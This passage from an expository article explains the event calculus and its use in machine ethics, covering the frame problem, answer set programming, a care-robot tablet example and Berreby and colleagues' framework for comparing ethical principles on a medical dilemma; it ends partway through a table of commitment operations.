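# The event calculus in ethical decision-making agents: representing actions, time and consequences

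## How the event calculus represents change

The event calculus is a formal logic for reasoning about change. Its user states which events happen and when, describes what each kind of event does, and derives which facts hold at which times. Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot, computer scientists at Imperial College London, published the first version in 1986 as *A Logic-based Calculus of Events*, intending it for databases and for understanding narratives. Since 2015, researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral reasoning into computer programs, have also used it to determine what each of an artificial agent's options would bring about. An agent needs to know this before it can apply most moral principles to its options, and the event calculus gives an exact, checkable way to work it out.

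### Events, fluents and time points

An event is something that happens at a time point and can change what is true. A fluent is a fact whose truth can change over time, such as "the patient is in pain". Time points can be real numbers, as in Murray Shanahan's tutorial *The Event Calculus Explained* (1999), or integers, as in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015), an early application of the calculus to machine ethics. Shanahan uses "action" and "event" as synonyms, but ethics has to distinguish the two. An action is an event that an agent performs, so a tablet dissolving in someone's stomach is an event but not an action.

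A handful of predicates connects these objects.

| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| Happens(e, t) | event e occurs at time t |
| Initiates(e, f, t) | if e occurs at t, fluent f is true afterwards |
| Terminates(e, f, t) | if e occurs at t, f is false afterwards |
| InitiallyP(f) | f is true at the start, time 0 |
| HoldsAt(f, t) | f is true at t |
| Clipped(t₁, f, t₂) | some event between t₁ and t₂ terminates f |

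The user writes the Happens, Initiates, Terminates and InitiallyP statements for the case at hand. HoldsAt and Clipped follow from axioms that stay the same for every case. The central one, in words: a fluent holds at a time if an earlier event initiated it and no event has terminated it since. In symbols:

$$HoldsAt(f,t_2) \leftarrow Happens(e,t_1) \wedge Initiates(e,f,t_1) \wedge t_1 < t_2 \wedge \neg Clipped(t_1,f,t_2)$$

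A companion axiom covers fluents that are true from the start, and a definition spells out what clipping is:

$$HoldsAt(f,t) \leftarrow InitiallyP(f) \wedge \neg Clipped(0,f,t)$$

$$Clipped(t_1,f,t_2) \leftrightarrow \exists e,t\,[Happens(e,t) \wedge t_1 < t < t_2 \wedge Terminates(e,f,t)]$$

Fluents are objects in this logic that a variable can range over, so one axiom can cover all of them. Because the inequalities are strict, a fluent is not yet true at the moment of the event that initiates it, and it is still true at the moment of the event that terminates it. An effect therefore always comes at least one step after its cause.

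### The frame problem and inertia

These axioms alone do not yield the expected conclusions. Shanahan shows this with a version of the Yale shooting scenario, a test case that Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott devised in 1987. Somebody loads a gun, then somebody sneezes, then somebody fires the gun at a victim who was alive at the start. The effect laws are that loading makes the gun loaded and that shooting a loaded gun kills the victim. In classical logic, it does not follow that the victim is dead at the end, because no formula rules out that the sneeze unloaded the gun, that a further, unmentioned event occurred, or that "sneeze" and "shoot" name the same event.

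The modeller can easily solve the naming problem by adding axioms stating that different names refer to different things. The remaining difficulty is the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified in 1969 while working on the situation calculus, an older logic of action. It is the problem of representing what actions change without also listing everything they don't change. That list grows quickly, since 50 kinds of event and 200 fluents make 10,000 pairs, and in nearly all of them the event doesn't affect the fluent.

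The remedy is inertia, the rule that a fluent keeps its truth value until an event changes it. The condition ¬Clipped in the axioms above enforces this rule, but only if we can infer that no clipping event occurred from the fact that none was recorded. Logicians have found two ways to justify this inference.

In logic programming it comes from negation as failure, which treats a statement as false when the program cannot derive it. Wang, Fodor and Kifer (2023), in *Knowledge Authoring for Rules and Actions*, use the calculus in a system that turns English sentences into logic, and a simplified version of it takes them just two rules. With the names adapted to the ones above, they look like this (":-" means "if", and a comma means "and"):

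```
holdsAt(F,T2)    :- happens(E,T1), initiates(E,F), T1 < T2, time(T2),
                    not clipped(T1,F,T2).
clipped(T1,F,T2) :- happens(E,T), terminates(E,F), T1 < T, T < T2,
                    time(T1), time(T2).
```

If the program contains no event that clips F, the attempt to derive `clipped` fails, `not clipped` succeeds, and F persists.

Classical logic has no such operator, so Shanahan turns to circumscription, a technique that McCarthy published in 1980. To circumscribe a predicate in a theory is to keep only those models of the theory in which the predicate is true of as little as possible. For a theory Φ and a predicate ρ the definition is

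$$CIRC[\Phi;\rho] \;=\; \Phi \wedge \neg\exists q\,[\Phi(q) \wedge q < \rho]$$

that is, Φ is true, and no predicate q with a strictly smaller extension than ρ could take ρ's place and leave Φ true. In most practical cases the effect is to turn "if" into "if and only if". For the shooting story, the circumscribed theory contains the statement that an event happens if and only if it is the loading at T₁, the sneeze at T₂ or the shot at T₃, and a similar statement for what each event initiates and terminates. Sneezing appears nowhere among the events that terminate "loaded". The gun is still loaded at T₃ and the victim dies.

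What gets minimised, and where, turns out to be delicate. Minimise all change at once, across the whole theory, and a perverse solution appears in which the gun mysteriously unloads itself during the wait: one odd change buys off another, the death, and the total is no greater. Hanks and McDermott built their example to expose exactly this. Shanahan's way round it is to split the theory and circumscribe the parts separately:

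$$CIRC[\Sigma;\,Initiates,\,Terminates] \wedge CIRC[\Delta;\,Happens] \wedge SC \wedge \Omega$$

Here Σ holds the effect laws, Δ the record of events and the initial state, SC the three axioms and Ω the axioms about names. Minimising Σ means assuming that events have no unexpected effects, and minimising Δ means assuming that no unexpected events occur. Neither minimisation includes the axioms that carry facts forward through time, so minimising cannot replace the victim's death with a spontaneous unloading of the gun.

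Either route makes the logic nonmonotonic, which means that new information can overturn an old conclusion. If a patient is drowsy at time 3, it follows by inertia that she is drowsy at time 4, but this no longer follows once someone adds to the record that a nurse gave her a stimulant at time 3. Berreby and colleagues see this as an advantage of the calculus, because moral judgements also change when extenuating circumstances come to light. A drawback is that, in their version, any fluent that the program cannot show to be true counts as false, so a patient whose file doesn't mention a penicillin allergy is treated as not having one. Shanahan's fuller calculus has separate axioms for when a fluent does not hold, and a fluent whose initial value isn't recorded stays open, true in some models and false in others.

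### Answer set programming

Most of the ethical agents in later sections run on answer set programming, or ASP, a style of logic programming in which a solver takes a set of rules and returns every stable set of conclusions, or answer set, that the rules allow. Stability has an exact meaning. Take a candidate set of conclusions. Delete every rule with a "not" condition that the candidate contradicts, strike out the "not" conditions from the rules that remain, and derive whatever follows. If the result is the candidate itself, neither more nor less, the candidate is an answer set. The two rules

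```
robot_helps :- not nurse_helps.
nurse_helps :- not robot_helps.
```

have two answer sets, one in which only the robot helps and one in which only the nurse does. A rule with nothing to the left of ":-" is an integrity constraint, and it discards every answer set in which its conditions are all true.

Circumscription and stable models do not agree in general. For the formula "whatever is not p is q", circumscribing both predicates makes each object either p or q but not both, while under the stable reading nothing is p and everything is q. Lee and Palla (2014), in *Reformulating the Situation Calculus and the Event Calculus in the General Theory*, proved that the two coincide on a large class of formulas, which they call canonical, and that the circumscribed parts of an event calculus theory belong to this class. A modeller can therefore write a theory in classical style and run it on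 an ASP solver without changing what follows from it, provided the domain is finite and fixed in advance. In Lee and Palla's experiments, the ASP approach also ran significantly faster than the DEC reasoner, the leading dedicated tool of the time, and handled recursive and disjunctive axioms that the DEC reasoner could not.

### A robot gives a patient a tablet

A small case shows the whole machinery at work. A care robot stands by a patient who is in pain. It has one tablet ready, and giving it makes the dispenser beep. Once the tablet is in her stomach her body absorbs it, which ends the pain and makes her drowsy. The complete ASP program, over five time points, is short:

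```
time(0..4).
initiates(give, in_stomach).      initiates(give, beep).
initiates(absorb, drowsy).        terminates(give, tablet_ready).
terminates(absorb, in_stomach).   terminates(absorb, in_pain).
needs(give, tablet_ready).        needs(absorb, in_stomach).
automatic(absorb).                momentary(beep).

holds(alive,0).  holds(in_pain,0).  holds(tablet_ready,0).
happens(give,1).

happens(E,T) :- automatic(E), time(T), not blocked(E,T).
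blocked(E,T) :- needs(E,F), time(T), not holds(F,T).
             :- happens(E,T), blocked(E,T).
holds(F,T+1) :- happens(E,T), initiates(E,F), time(T+1).
holds(F,T+1) :- holds(F,T), not clipped(F,T), not momentary(F), time(T+1).
clipped(F,T) :- happens(E,T), terminates(E,F).
```

The top block describes the effects and preconditions of events. A precondition is a fluent that must hold for the event to occur. The middle block gives the initial state and the robot's one action. The last block follows Berreby and colleagues' discrete version of the event calculus, in which effects appear exactly one step after their cause. This block is general and could be used unchanged for a quite different story.

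Two features of the program go beyond the simple calculus. Absorption is an automatic event: it occurs as soon as its preconditions hold, without any agent choosing it. Berreby and colleagues present such events as one of their contributions, though Shanahan's tutorial already has a close relative, the triggered event, with a vessel that starts to overflow when the water reaches its rim. The beep is a non-inertial fluent, exempt from the persistence rule, and lasts for a single time point. (Berreby and colleagues describe such a fluent as true only at the moment of the initiating event. Their rules make it true one step later, and a solver follows the rules.)

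The program has exactly one answer set. The trace, meaning the list of which events occur and which fluents hold at each time point, is this:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | none | give | absorb | none | none |
| alive | true | true | true | true | true |
| in pain | true | true | true | false | false |
| tablet ready | true | true | false | false | false |
| tablet in stomach | false | false | true | false | false |
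| beep | false | false | true | false | false |
| drowsy | false | false | false | true | true |

At time 0 nothing happens, and the three initial fluents carry over to time 1 by inertia. At time 1 the robot acts, which it can do because the tablet is ready. At time 2 the tablet is in the stomach and the dispenser beeps. The precondition of absorption now holds, so absorption occurs at once, while the patient is still in pain. From time 3 onwards the pain is gone and the patient is drowsy, and the drowsiness persists because no later event terminates it. No event affects "alive", so it also persists, and nobody has to write a rule that tablets and beeps leave it unchanged.

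The rows for the beep and for the tablet in the stomach look identical, but the two states end for different reasons. The beep stops on its own, whereas the tablet would stay in the stomach indefinitely if absorption did not remove it. If the modeller forgot to include that effect, absorption would occur again at times 3 and 4 because its precondition would still hold. Such mistakes are easy to make, but a modeller can easily spot them in a five-column trace.

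### Predicting, explaining and planning

So far the program only predicts, deducing facts from events and effect laws. Shanahan points out that the same logic also supports abduction and induction. Abduction uses the laws and some known facts to find events that would explain those facts. Induction finds the laws from facts and events, as when a system learns what a drug does from many records.

Abduction covers two jobs that feel quite different in practice, explaining an observation and finding a plan. To see both, replace the line `happens(give,1).` with the choice rule

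```
{ happens(give,T) } :- time(T).
```

which permits the robot to give the tablet at any time point without requiring it to. The program now has six answer sets. Each describes one scenario, a possible course of events fixed by which actions the robot performs and when. In five of them it gives the tablet, at 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. In the sixth it never does, and since it could have, this is an omission: the patient is in pain throughout. Now suppose that a nurse finds the patient drowsy at time 3 and knows that she was alert at 2. Two integrity constraints express the observation, and they leave one answer set, with the tablet given at 1. Had the nurse known only that the patient was drowsy at 4, three explanations would have survived, with the tablet at 0, 1 or 2.

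In planning, the constraint describes a goal instead of an observation. If it requires that the patient be out of pain by time 4, the solver returns the same three answer sets, now as plans. *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (Kakas, Mancarella and colleagues, 2014) builds an agent architecture on abductive variants of the calculus, which handle planning, reacting to changes and reasoning about time. Its running example is a businessman's personal communicator that has to arrange his trip from Madrid to Denver. The communicator plans to buy the ticket online and, before acting, checks that it has a connection and that tickets to Denver are on sale there. It then adds a hotel booking to the plan because it finds that the visa form requires an American address.

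A goal of this kind does not limit how the agent may reach it. If the robot's possible actions include giving a lethal overdose, and an effect law specifies that this ends the pain, the solver returns a plan using the overdose along with the other plans.

### Indirect, joint and uncertain effects

Shanahan's tutorial extends the simple axioms step by step to handle more realistic cases, starting with indirect effects. In a variant of the shooting story, the victim is a turkey that is walking when the shot is fired, and the axioms should imply that it stops. Adding the natural constraint that whatever is walking is alive at every time point produces a contradiction, because inertia keeps the turkey walking after its death. A law about effects avoids this by stating that any event that terminates "alive" also terminates "walking". A modeller of hospital care faces the same choice whenever one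 condition of a patient depends on another.

Some effects depend on what else happens at the same moment. Lifting only one side of a full soup bowl spills the soup, but lifting both sides together raises the bowl without spilling it. The extended calculus represents this with a predicate stating that one event cancels a simultaneous event's effect on a given fluent.

The predicate Releases is used for events with no fixed outcome, and it frees a fluent from inertia. If somebody spins the cylinder of a revolver, as in Russian roulette, "loaded" is released, and the theory then has models in which the victim dies and others in which the victim lives. Shanahan calls his own first formalisation of this case flawed because a released fluent may switch between true and false any number of times before the shot. He prefers to use a separate, non-inertial fluent whose value at the instant of the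 event determines the outcome, as in a coin toss. Neither method expresses how likely each outcome is, but probabilistic versions of the calculus do.

### How the calculus developed

Kowalski and Sergot wrote their version as a logic program, using Horn clauses (rules with a single conclusion) and negation as failure, and treated events as more basic than time. They did this two years before Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz defined the stable models on which ASP rests. Kowalski simplified the system for database updates in a 1986 technical report, which grew into a journal article (Kowalski 1992), and Kave Eshghi showed in 1988 that the event calculus can be used for planning through abduction. In the 1990s the work moved to classical logic. Shanahan's *A Circumscriptive Calculus of Events* (1995) added constraints between fluents, concurrent events, non-deterministic effects and continuous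 change, and his book *Solving the Frame Problem* followed in 1997. In *The Event-Calculus in Classical Logic* (1999), Miller and Shanahan set out several alternative groups of axioms, which they revised in 2002. Erik Mueller, who also wrote the DEC reasoner, restricted time to the integers in his discrete event calculus of 2004, which let him translate problems into propositional logic and use fast general-purpose solvers. Lee and Palla's translation into ASP returned the calculus to logic programming, and a web page for the DEC reasoner, *Event calculus answer set programming*, provides ASP files for Kowalski's simplified version, Miller and Shanahan's version and Mueller's.

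### Ethical terms

Deciding whether the robot ought to give the tablet requires an ethical theory, and researchers have mostly paired the event calculus with consequentialist or deontological theories. In consequentialist theories, whether an action is right depends only on its consequences. Utilitarianism, the best-known example, adds up the welfare of everyone affected and counts each person equally. In deontological theories, some duties and prohibitions, such as a duty not to lie or not to use a person merely as a means, bind an agent even when breaking them would lead to a better result.

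The doctrine of double effect draws on both. It concerns actions that have a good effect and a bad one, and the philosopher Philippa Foot brought it to wide attention in a paper of 1967. Berreby and colleagues state it as four conditions, all of which an action must meet to be permissible:

1. Nature of the act: the action in itself is morally good or indifferent.
2. Means and end: the good effect does not come about by means of the bad effect.
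3. Right intention: the agent intends only the good effect, and the bad effect is at most an unintended side effect.
4. Proportionality: the good effect is at least equivalent to the bad one.

Giving the tablet easily meets every condition except the third, if one grants that drowsiness matters less than pain. The act is harmless in itself. Absorption causes both relief and drowsiness at the same moment, and neither causes the other. The third condition can't be checked because the trace doesn't record what the robot intended.

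The fourth condition on its own is an ordinary consequentialist test. The other three distinguish cases in which the same number of people die but the verdicts differ. The standard pair of such cases comes from the trolley problem, which also goes back to Foot's paper. In the switch version, a train is heading for five workmen on the track and will kill them if the agent does nothing. The agent can throw a switch that sends the train onto a side track, where it will kill one person walking there. In the push version, there is no switch, but an onlooker stands on a bridge above the line. If the agent pushes the onlooker off the bridge, the train will hit and kill him and then stop, and the five will live.

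Both actions kill one person and save five, but people tend to accept the switch and reject the push. Berreby and colleagues cite research that found this pattern across demographically different groups. The doctrine accounts for the difference through its second and third conditions. In the switch case, the walker's death contributes nothing to the rescue, because the five are safe once the train leaves their track, whether or not anyone is on the other one. In the bridge case, the rescue depends on the onlooker being hit, because that stops the train. The first condition does not separate the cases as Berreby and colleagues read it, because they consider a push in itself morally indifferent, unlike a theft or a lie.

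## A morally neutral model of events under exchangeable ethical theories

The trace of the care robot's tablet contains pain, drowsiness and a beep, but no moral term. Berreby and colleagues think an ethical agent's model of the world should always leave out moral terms. Their 2015 paper proposed an "ethics-free" account of events with a separate layer of ethical rules on top. In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) developed this proposal into a framework that lets a modeller swap one ethical theory for another without changing the description of the case. They want the program to do the moral reasoning instead of the programmer.

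### The dispute over built-in moral labels

Their position is partly a reaction to a program from 2007. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, wrote separate models for six versions of the trolley problem. Their system generates the available decisions as hypotheses, derives what each would lead to, discards those that violate a constraint and ranks the rest by how good the outcome is. The rules about killing that Berreby and colleagues quote look like this in the notation used above:

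```
end(saveMen, niKill(N)) :- turnSide, kill(N).
end(saveMen, iKill(N))  :- human(X), stopTrain(X), kill(N).
intentionalKilling      :- end(saveMen, iKill(N)).
                        :- intentionalKilling.
```

The first rule covers the switch version. If the train turns onto the side track and N people die there, the five men survive and the killing is not intentional (`niKill`). The second rule covers the push version, where a human being stops the train and the killing is intentional (`iKill`). The last two lines discard every decision that involves an intentional killing.

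Berreby and colleagues object that whoever writes these rules has already settled the moral question. The programmer's choice of label determines whether the agent intends the death. Every new case needs its own program with its own labels, even if it shares most of its facts with an old one. The programmer also specifies how an action relates to its consequences instead of letting the program infer it, so the program has no account of causation and offers no basis for judging responsibility. It also provides no way to compare ethical theories.

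Most of this criticism is fair, and Pereira and Saptawijaya say themselves that they model each case separately. But Berreby and colleagues go too far when they claim that nothing in the conditions of the second rule indicates whether the killing is intentional. Those conditions include the fact that a human being stops the train, which makes the push a case of using someone as a means. The rules also let the program distinguish between actions. When Pereira and Saptawijaya place a rock next to the man on the bridge, the program derives that shoving the rock saves the five without killing anyone, while shoving the man is an intentional killing. However, the program lacks a general definition of intentional killing that it could apply to cases nobody has labelled yet.

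Saptawijaya and Pereira called their 2007 program a preliminary attempt at a toolkit for arbitrarily chosen moral rules. In *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics* (2015), they acknowledged that their definition of intentional killing depends on the rules of each case and on the moral doctrine the modeller wants to uphold. By then they had a second method, which does not require the modeller to label a killing as intentional. It tests whether the agent would have failed to reach its goal if the harm had not occurred. If so, the harm was a means to the goal and the action is impermissible. This method answers the main objection to the 2007 program, although Berreby and colleagues repeated that objection in 2017 and 2018.

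Saptawijaya and Pereira also made moral rules exchangeable. In their demonstration, a robot has to rescue a princess by defeating one of two guards, a ninja or a giant spider, and each moral rule can be switched on or off by name. With the utilitarian rule on, the robot fights a guard only if it expects to survive, so it picks the ninja. If the princess then forbids it to kill a human, no acceptable plan remains. She switches on a "knight" rule, which requires her rescue at any cost, and the robot fights the spider and dies. They wrote these rules in terms of guards and fights, so the rules can't be applied to other settings, such as a hospital. Berreby and colleagues want to write an ethical theory once and apply it to any case.

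### Four models

In the 2017 framework, the agent tries out each action in a simulation and then judges the result. The judgement passes through four models.

| Model | Takes in | Modeller supplies | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | the actions performed | initial situation; events with their effects and preconditions | event trace |
| Causal | event trace; effects and preconditions | a definition of cause and consequence | causal trace: what led to what |
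| The Good | the events of the case | rights or values, their weights, and which events respect or violate them | a valuation of events as good or bad |
| The Right | causal trace; also the valuation of events, if the theory considers consequences | ethical principles, with any aims or prohibitions they mention | each action as permissible or impermissible |

"The Good" is what makes a state of affairs valuable, and "the Right" is what an agent may do. A consequentialist needs an account of the Good before deciding what is right, whereas a plain ban on killing can skip the third model altogether. With one model of each kind, the framework is F = ⟨A, C, G, R⟩, and for a set of performed actions 𝒜 the permissible ones are

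$$Permissible(F,\mathcal{A})=\{\alpha\in\mathcal{A} \mid A,C,G,R \models permissible(\alpha)\}$$

The general axioms of the action model stay fixed. The modeller can replace the other parts, including the rules for causing and preventing, one at a time and see which verdicts change.

Comparing options requires an addition to the calculus. The choice rule for the robot's tablet put each scenario in its own answer set. A rule in one answer set can't refer to another, so the rules can't apply a theory that requires the agent to choose the best option available. Berreby and colleagues therefore add an argument to the predicates, so that `holds(S,F,T)` means that fluent F holds at time T in simulation S. All the simulations start from the same situation and appear in one answer set, where the ethical rules can compare them.

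### How much an event weighs

The model of the Good can use values, rights or both. An event is good in relation to a value, such as helpfulness, if it displays that value, bad if it displays the opposite, and neutral if it does neither. An event that involves people is bad in relation to a right if it negates the right and good otherwise, with no neutral case. Because the rule for good events uses negation as failure, such an event counts as good unless the program contains the information that it negates the right.

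Three numbers then determine the event's weight: the number of people involved (n), the weight of the group they belong to (g) and the weight of the right or value at stake (v). Berreby and colleagues suggest that saving children might count for more than saving adults, and the right to life for more than the right to property. The program multiplies the three numbers, adds up the products for everything in relation to which the event is good, and subtracts those for everything in relation to which it is bad:

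$$w(e)=\sum_{m\in Good(e)} n\,g\,v_m\;-\sum_{m\in Bad(e)} n\,g\,v_m$$

Suppose a robot's announcement is helpful but impolite to five adults, each with a weight of 1. If helpfulness weighs 3 and politeness 1, the event weighs 5·1·3 − 5·1·1 = 10. An action's total weight is the sum of the weights of the events it causes.

Multiplying in this way fixes an exchange rate between any two goods and between any two groups. Because a group's weight is the same for every value, it also excludes some plausible views, such as the view that autonomy matters more for adults and safety more for children. Berreby and colleagues mention this example and present their scheme as one of many possible schemes.

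Eight principles make up the model of the Right. Each specifies when an action is impermissible, and everything else is permissible by default.

| Principle | An action is impermissible if |
|---|---|
| No purely harmful actions | it has bad consequences and no good ones |
| Least bad consequence | its worst consequence is worse than another action's worst |
| Benefits versus costs | its total is negative |
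| Act utilitarianism | another action has a higher total |
| Rule utilitarianism | the totals of all actions under the same moral rule add up to less than zero |
| Code of conduct | it causes something the code prohibits, here killing |
| Kant's formula | it causes an event that involves people and is not its aim |
| Double effect | it is bad in itself, has a negative total, or achieves good by means of harm |

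### The medical dilemma

Berreby and colleagues apply all eight to one case. A doctor has three experimental treatments for a severe disease and simulates giving each to 100 patients. Alpha cures 15, kills 20 and leaves 65 unchanged. Beta cures 30, kills 25 and leaves 45 unchanged. Gamma cures 50, kills 30 and leaves 20 unchanged, but 30 of its cures depend on organs taken from the 30 patients it kills. The paper introduces these figures as success rates, but the program treats them as exact headcounts.

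In each simulation, the doctor gives the treatment at time 0. Its effects satisfy the preconditions of three automatic events, which occur at time 1. One cures some patients, another kills some, and the third, called `null`, covers those for whom nothing changes. Under Gamma, the deaths make a further cure possible, and 30 more patients recover at time 2. Gamma is therefore the only one of the three treatments whose causal trace contains a path from the killing to the second cure.

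The doctor first takes helpfulness to be the only value. Curing is helpful, killing is the opposite and `null` is neither, and all the weights are 1. In the second version the right to life replaces helpfulness. Killing negates this right, while curing does not. Neither does `null`, and since the program also contains the statement that `null` involves people, the unaffected patients count as good. The paper gives no totals for this version, but they follow from its rules:

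| | Cured | Killed | Unaffected | Total, helpfulness | Total, right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | 15 − 20 = −5 | 15 + 65 − 20 = 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 30 − 25 = +5 | 30 + 45 − 25 = 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 − 30 = +20 | 50 + 20 − 30 = 40 |

The order of the three treatments has reversed. These are the published verdicts, with the four that differ between the versions in bold:

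| Principle | Helpfulness: Alpha | Beta | Gamma | Right to life: Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful actions | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Least bad consequence | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Benefits versus costs | no | yes | yes | **yes** | yes | yes |
| Act utilitarianism | no | no | yes | **yes** | no | **no** |
| Rule utilitarianism | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
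| Code of conduct | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Kant's formula | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Double effect | no | yes | no | **yes** | yes | no |

These verdicts all agree with the calculated totals. With helpfulness as the value, act utilitarianism permits only Gamma, which has the highest total, and the principle of benefits versus costs rules out Alpha, whose total is negative. The principle of the least bad consequence selects Alpha because it results in 20 deaths, compared with 25 or 30 for the other treatments. Rule utilitarianism permits even Alpha because the doctor puts all three treatments under one rule about "uncertain cures" and their totals add up to +20. The doctrine of double effect permits only Beta, because Alpha does more harm than good and Gamma cures people through other people's deaths.

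When the right to life replaces helpfulness as the value, act utilitarianism switches from Gamma to Alpha, because the 65 patients for whom Alpha does nothing now count as +1 each. Every patient counts as +1 unless the treatment kills them, so the total is always 100 minus twice the number of deaths, and cures no longer make any difference. A sugar pill with no effect, which isn't an option for the doctor in the program, would score 100 and beat all three treatments. With helpfulness as the value, it would score 0 and lose to Beta and Gamma.

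*Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) revised the rule. To count as good, an event must now restore the condition a right protects, rather than merely not violate the right. The article also drops the event for unaffected patients. It doesn't evaluate the treatments by the right to life, but doing so with its rules and the same weights gives −20, −25 and −30, because a cure doesn't restore anyone's life. Act utilitarianism would still choose Alpha. The principle of benefits versus costs, which permitted all three treatments in 2017, would forbid all three.

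### The rule for Kant's formula

Kant's formula requires people never to treat anyone merely as a means. The 2017 version of it is a single rule, which in simplified notation looks like this:

```
impermissible(A) :- causes(A,E), involves_people(E), not aim(A,E).
```

An action A is impermissible if it has a consequence E that involves people and is not A's aim. The doctor's declared aim is to cure. The event `null` involves people whenever it covers at least one patient, and it is not a cure, so the rule forbids any treatment that leaves a patient unaffected. A drug that cured 99 people and did nothing for the hundredth would be impermissible, although nobody has used the hundredth patient for anything. The error doesn't show in the table because all three treatments also kill, which is enough to forbid them.

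The rule is too lenient in the opposite case. If a poisoner gives a drug with the declared aim of killing the patient, and the death is its only consequence, the condition `not aim(A,E)` fails and the action is permissible. The 2018 version counts people as involved only if an event is bad for them, which solves the problem of the unaffected patient but still permits the poisoning. It also still treats every unintended harm as though the agent had used the victim, so it is stricter about side effects than the doctrine of double effect. Berreby and colleagues caution that theirs is one of many possible translations of these principles into logic.

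### Testing the claim of neutrality

The framework delivers much of what its authors promise. They replaced helpfulness with the right to life without changing what the drugs do. In 2018 they also applied several of the same principles to a trolley case, where the double-effect rules that reject Gamma also reject the push. Pereira and Saptawijaya's 2007 program would have needed new labels to do this. But a description without moral words can still influence the verdict, because the modeller chooses which events and fluents it contains.

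The 2017 program isn't entirely free of moral words, because it uses the same predicate, `effect`, for the effects of drugs and for the claim that killing displays the opposite of helpfulness. If the whole program runs at once, "displays helpfulness" becomes a fluent that cures make true, alongside the medical facts. This was easy to fix, and the 2018 version has a separate predicate for values.

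The division of patients into groups is harder to keep neutral. In the 2017 model, one event kills all of a treatment's victims, so the worst consequences of the three treatments are 20, 25 and 30 deaths, and the principle of the least bad consequence permits only Alpha. The 2018 model has twenty groups of five patients, and a separate event cures or kills each group. The worst single consequence of every treatment is then five deaths, so the same principle permits all three. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that splitting up an effect changes its evaluation, and they add a second version of the principle, which sums all the harm and again permits only Alpha. In their trolley model, by contrast, one crash kills a whole group of people, whatever its size.

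Even an event's name can affect whether a rule applies to it. The 2017 code of conduct forbids any action that causes an event called `kill`. In the trolley model, people die in an event called `crash`, so the rule would not cover their deaths. The 2018 article therefore offers a second version that forbids causing any event that ends someone's life. This version is better, but it works only if the modeller has included a fluent for being alive.

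The modeller also decides what counts as an action. A surgeon chooses to perform a transplant, but in the 2018 model transplants are automatic events that follow whenever the doctor gives Gamma. According to the article, giving Gamma stands for a decision to follow the whole Gamma protocol. The doctor therefore cannot give the drug and then refuse to use the organs, and the framework never evaluates that option. The modeller also chooses the scope of each moral rule. In 2017, Alpha shared a rule with Beta and Gamma and was permissible for a rule utilitarian. In 2018 it falls under a separate rule about not supporting animal testing, and its total of −5 makes it impermissible.

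Weights are moral judgments, and the framework rightly puts them in the model of the Good, but it provides no guidance on choosing them, and the results are sensitive to them. In the medical dilemma, a cure exactly cancels out a death. If a death counts for as much as two cures, the totals become −25 for Alpha, −20 for Beta and −10 for Gamma, and the principle of benefits versus costs forbids every treatment. Once a death counts for more than three and a half cures, act utilitarianism switches from Gamma to Alpha. In 2018, Berreby and colleagues introduced separate weights for good and bad because people often consider doing harm worse than failing to do good, but they left both at 1 in their examples.

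They tested a second value, respect for the dead, which each transplant violates. Giving it the same weight as helpfulness lowers Gamma's total from +20 to −10, so act utilitarianism permits Beta instead. This switch to Beta would occur at any weight above half that of helpfulness. But rule utilitarianism now forbids Beta, although nothing about Beta has changed, because Beta shares a rule with Gamma and their totals now add up to −5.

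So moral judgement still enters through the description of the case, but these choices leave more for the program to work out than a label like `iKill` does. Somebody writes that label for one case, and it settles the verdict there directly. The size of a patient group affects the verdict only through general rules, and a critic who disagrees with the size can change it and rerun the program with the same rules.

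The framework also does not specify which of its eight principles an agent should follow. With helpfulness as the value, four principles permit Beta and four forbid it. Berreby and colleagues relate some of the principles by showing that whatever the doctrine of double effect permits also passes the test of benefits versus costs, and that whatever passes this test is not purely harmful. Principles that choose the best available option always permit something, but their verdicts can change when a new option appears. Those that set a fixed standard can forbid every option, as the code of conduct forbids every treatment open to the doctor here. Most of these judge each action without regard to the alternatives, but rule utilitarianism adds up the totals of all the actions under a rule. The 2017 paper deals only with the assessment of actions and leaves the agent to decide what to do with the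 results. A thesis proposal from SCAI, the Sorbonne's centre for artificial intelligence, finds the same gap in earlier attempts to base machine ethics on causal models or action languages. According to the proposal, these attempts do not really deal with ethical conflicts and have no operators for obligation and permission.

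## Duties, beliefs and intentions written into the calculus

Berreby and colleagues describe events without reference to duties and apply ethical principles afterwards. Other researchers think such a description omits facts that ethical judgments depend on. Suppose a care robot doesn't bring water to a thirsty patient. It has wronged her if it had promised to, but perhaps not otherwise. A trace can list the promise as an event, but the promise's only lasting effect is a duty, which purely physical fluents can't represent. They also can't represent what the robot believed or intended.

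There are two ways to write duties, beliefs and intentions into the event calculus. One treats duties as fluents and leaves the axioms unchanged. The other adds operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention and obligation.

### Duties as fluents

A duty begins and ends, so the event calculus can represent it in the same way as pain or drowsiness. Hernandez Marin and Sartor (1999), in *Time and norms*, used the calculus to formalise norms for an audience of researchers in AI and law. Yolum and Singh (2003), in *Reasoning About Commitments in the Event Calculus*, used it for electronic trade. They write C(x, y, p) for a commitment by a debtor x to a creditor y to bring about the condition p. A conditional commitment CC(x, y, p, q) means that x will owe y the condition q once p is true, as when a merchant commits to deliver goods if the customer pays. Agents can do six things with a commitment:

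| Operation | Performed by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Create | debtor | the commitment begins |
| Discharge | debtor | it ends because the debtor has carried it out |
| Cancel | debtor | it ends although the debtor has not carried it out |
| Release | creditor | it ends because the creditor gives up the claim |
| Assign | creditor | someone else becomes the creditor |
| Delegate | debtor | someone else becomes the debtor |

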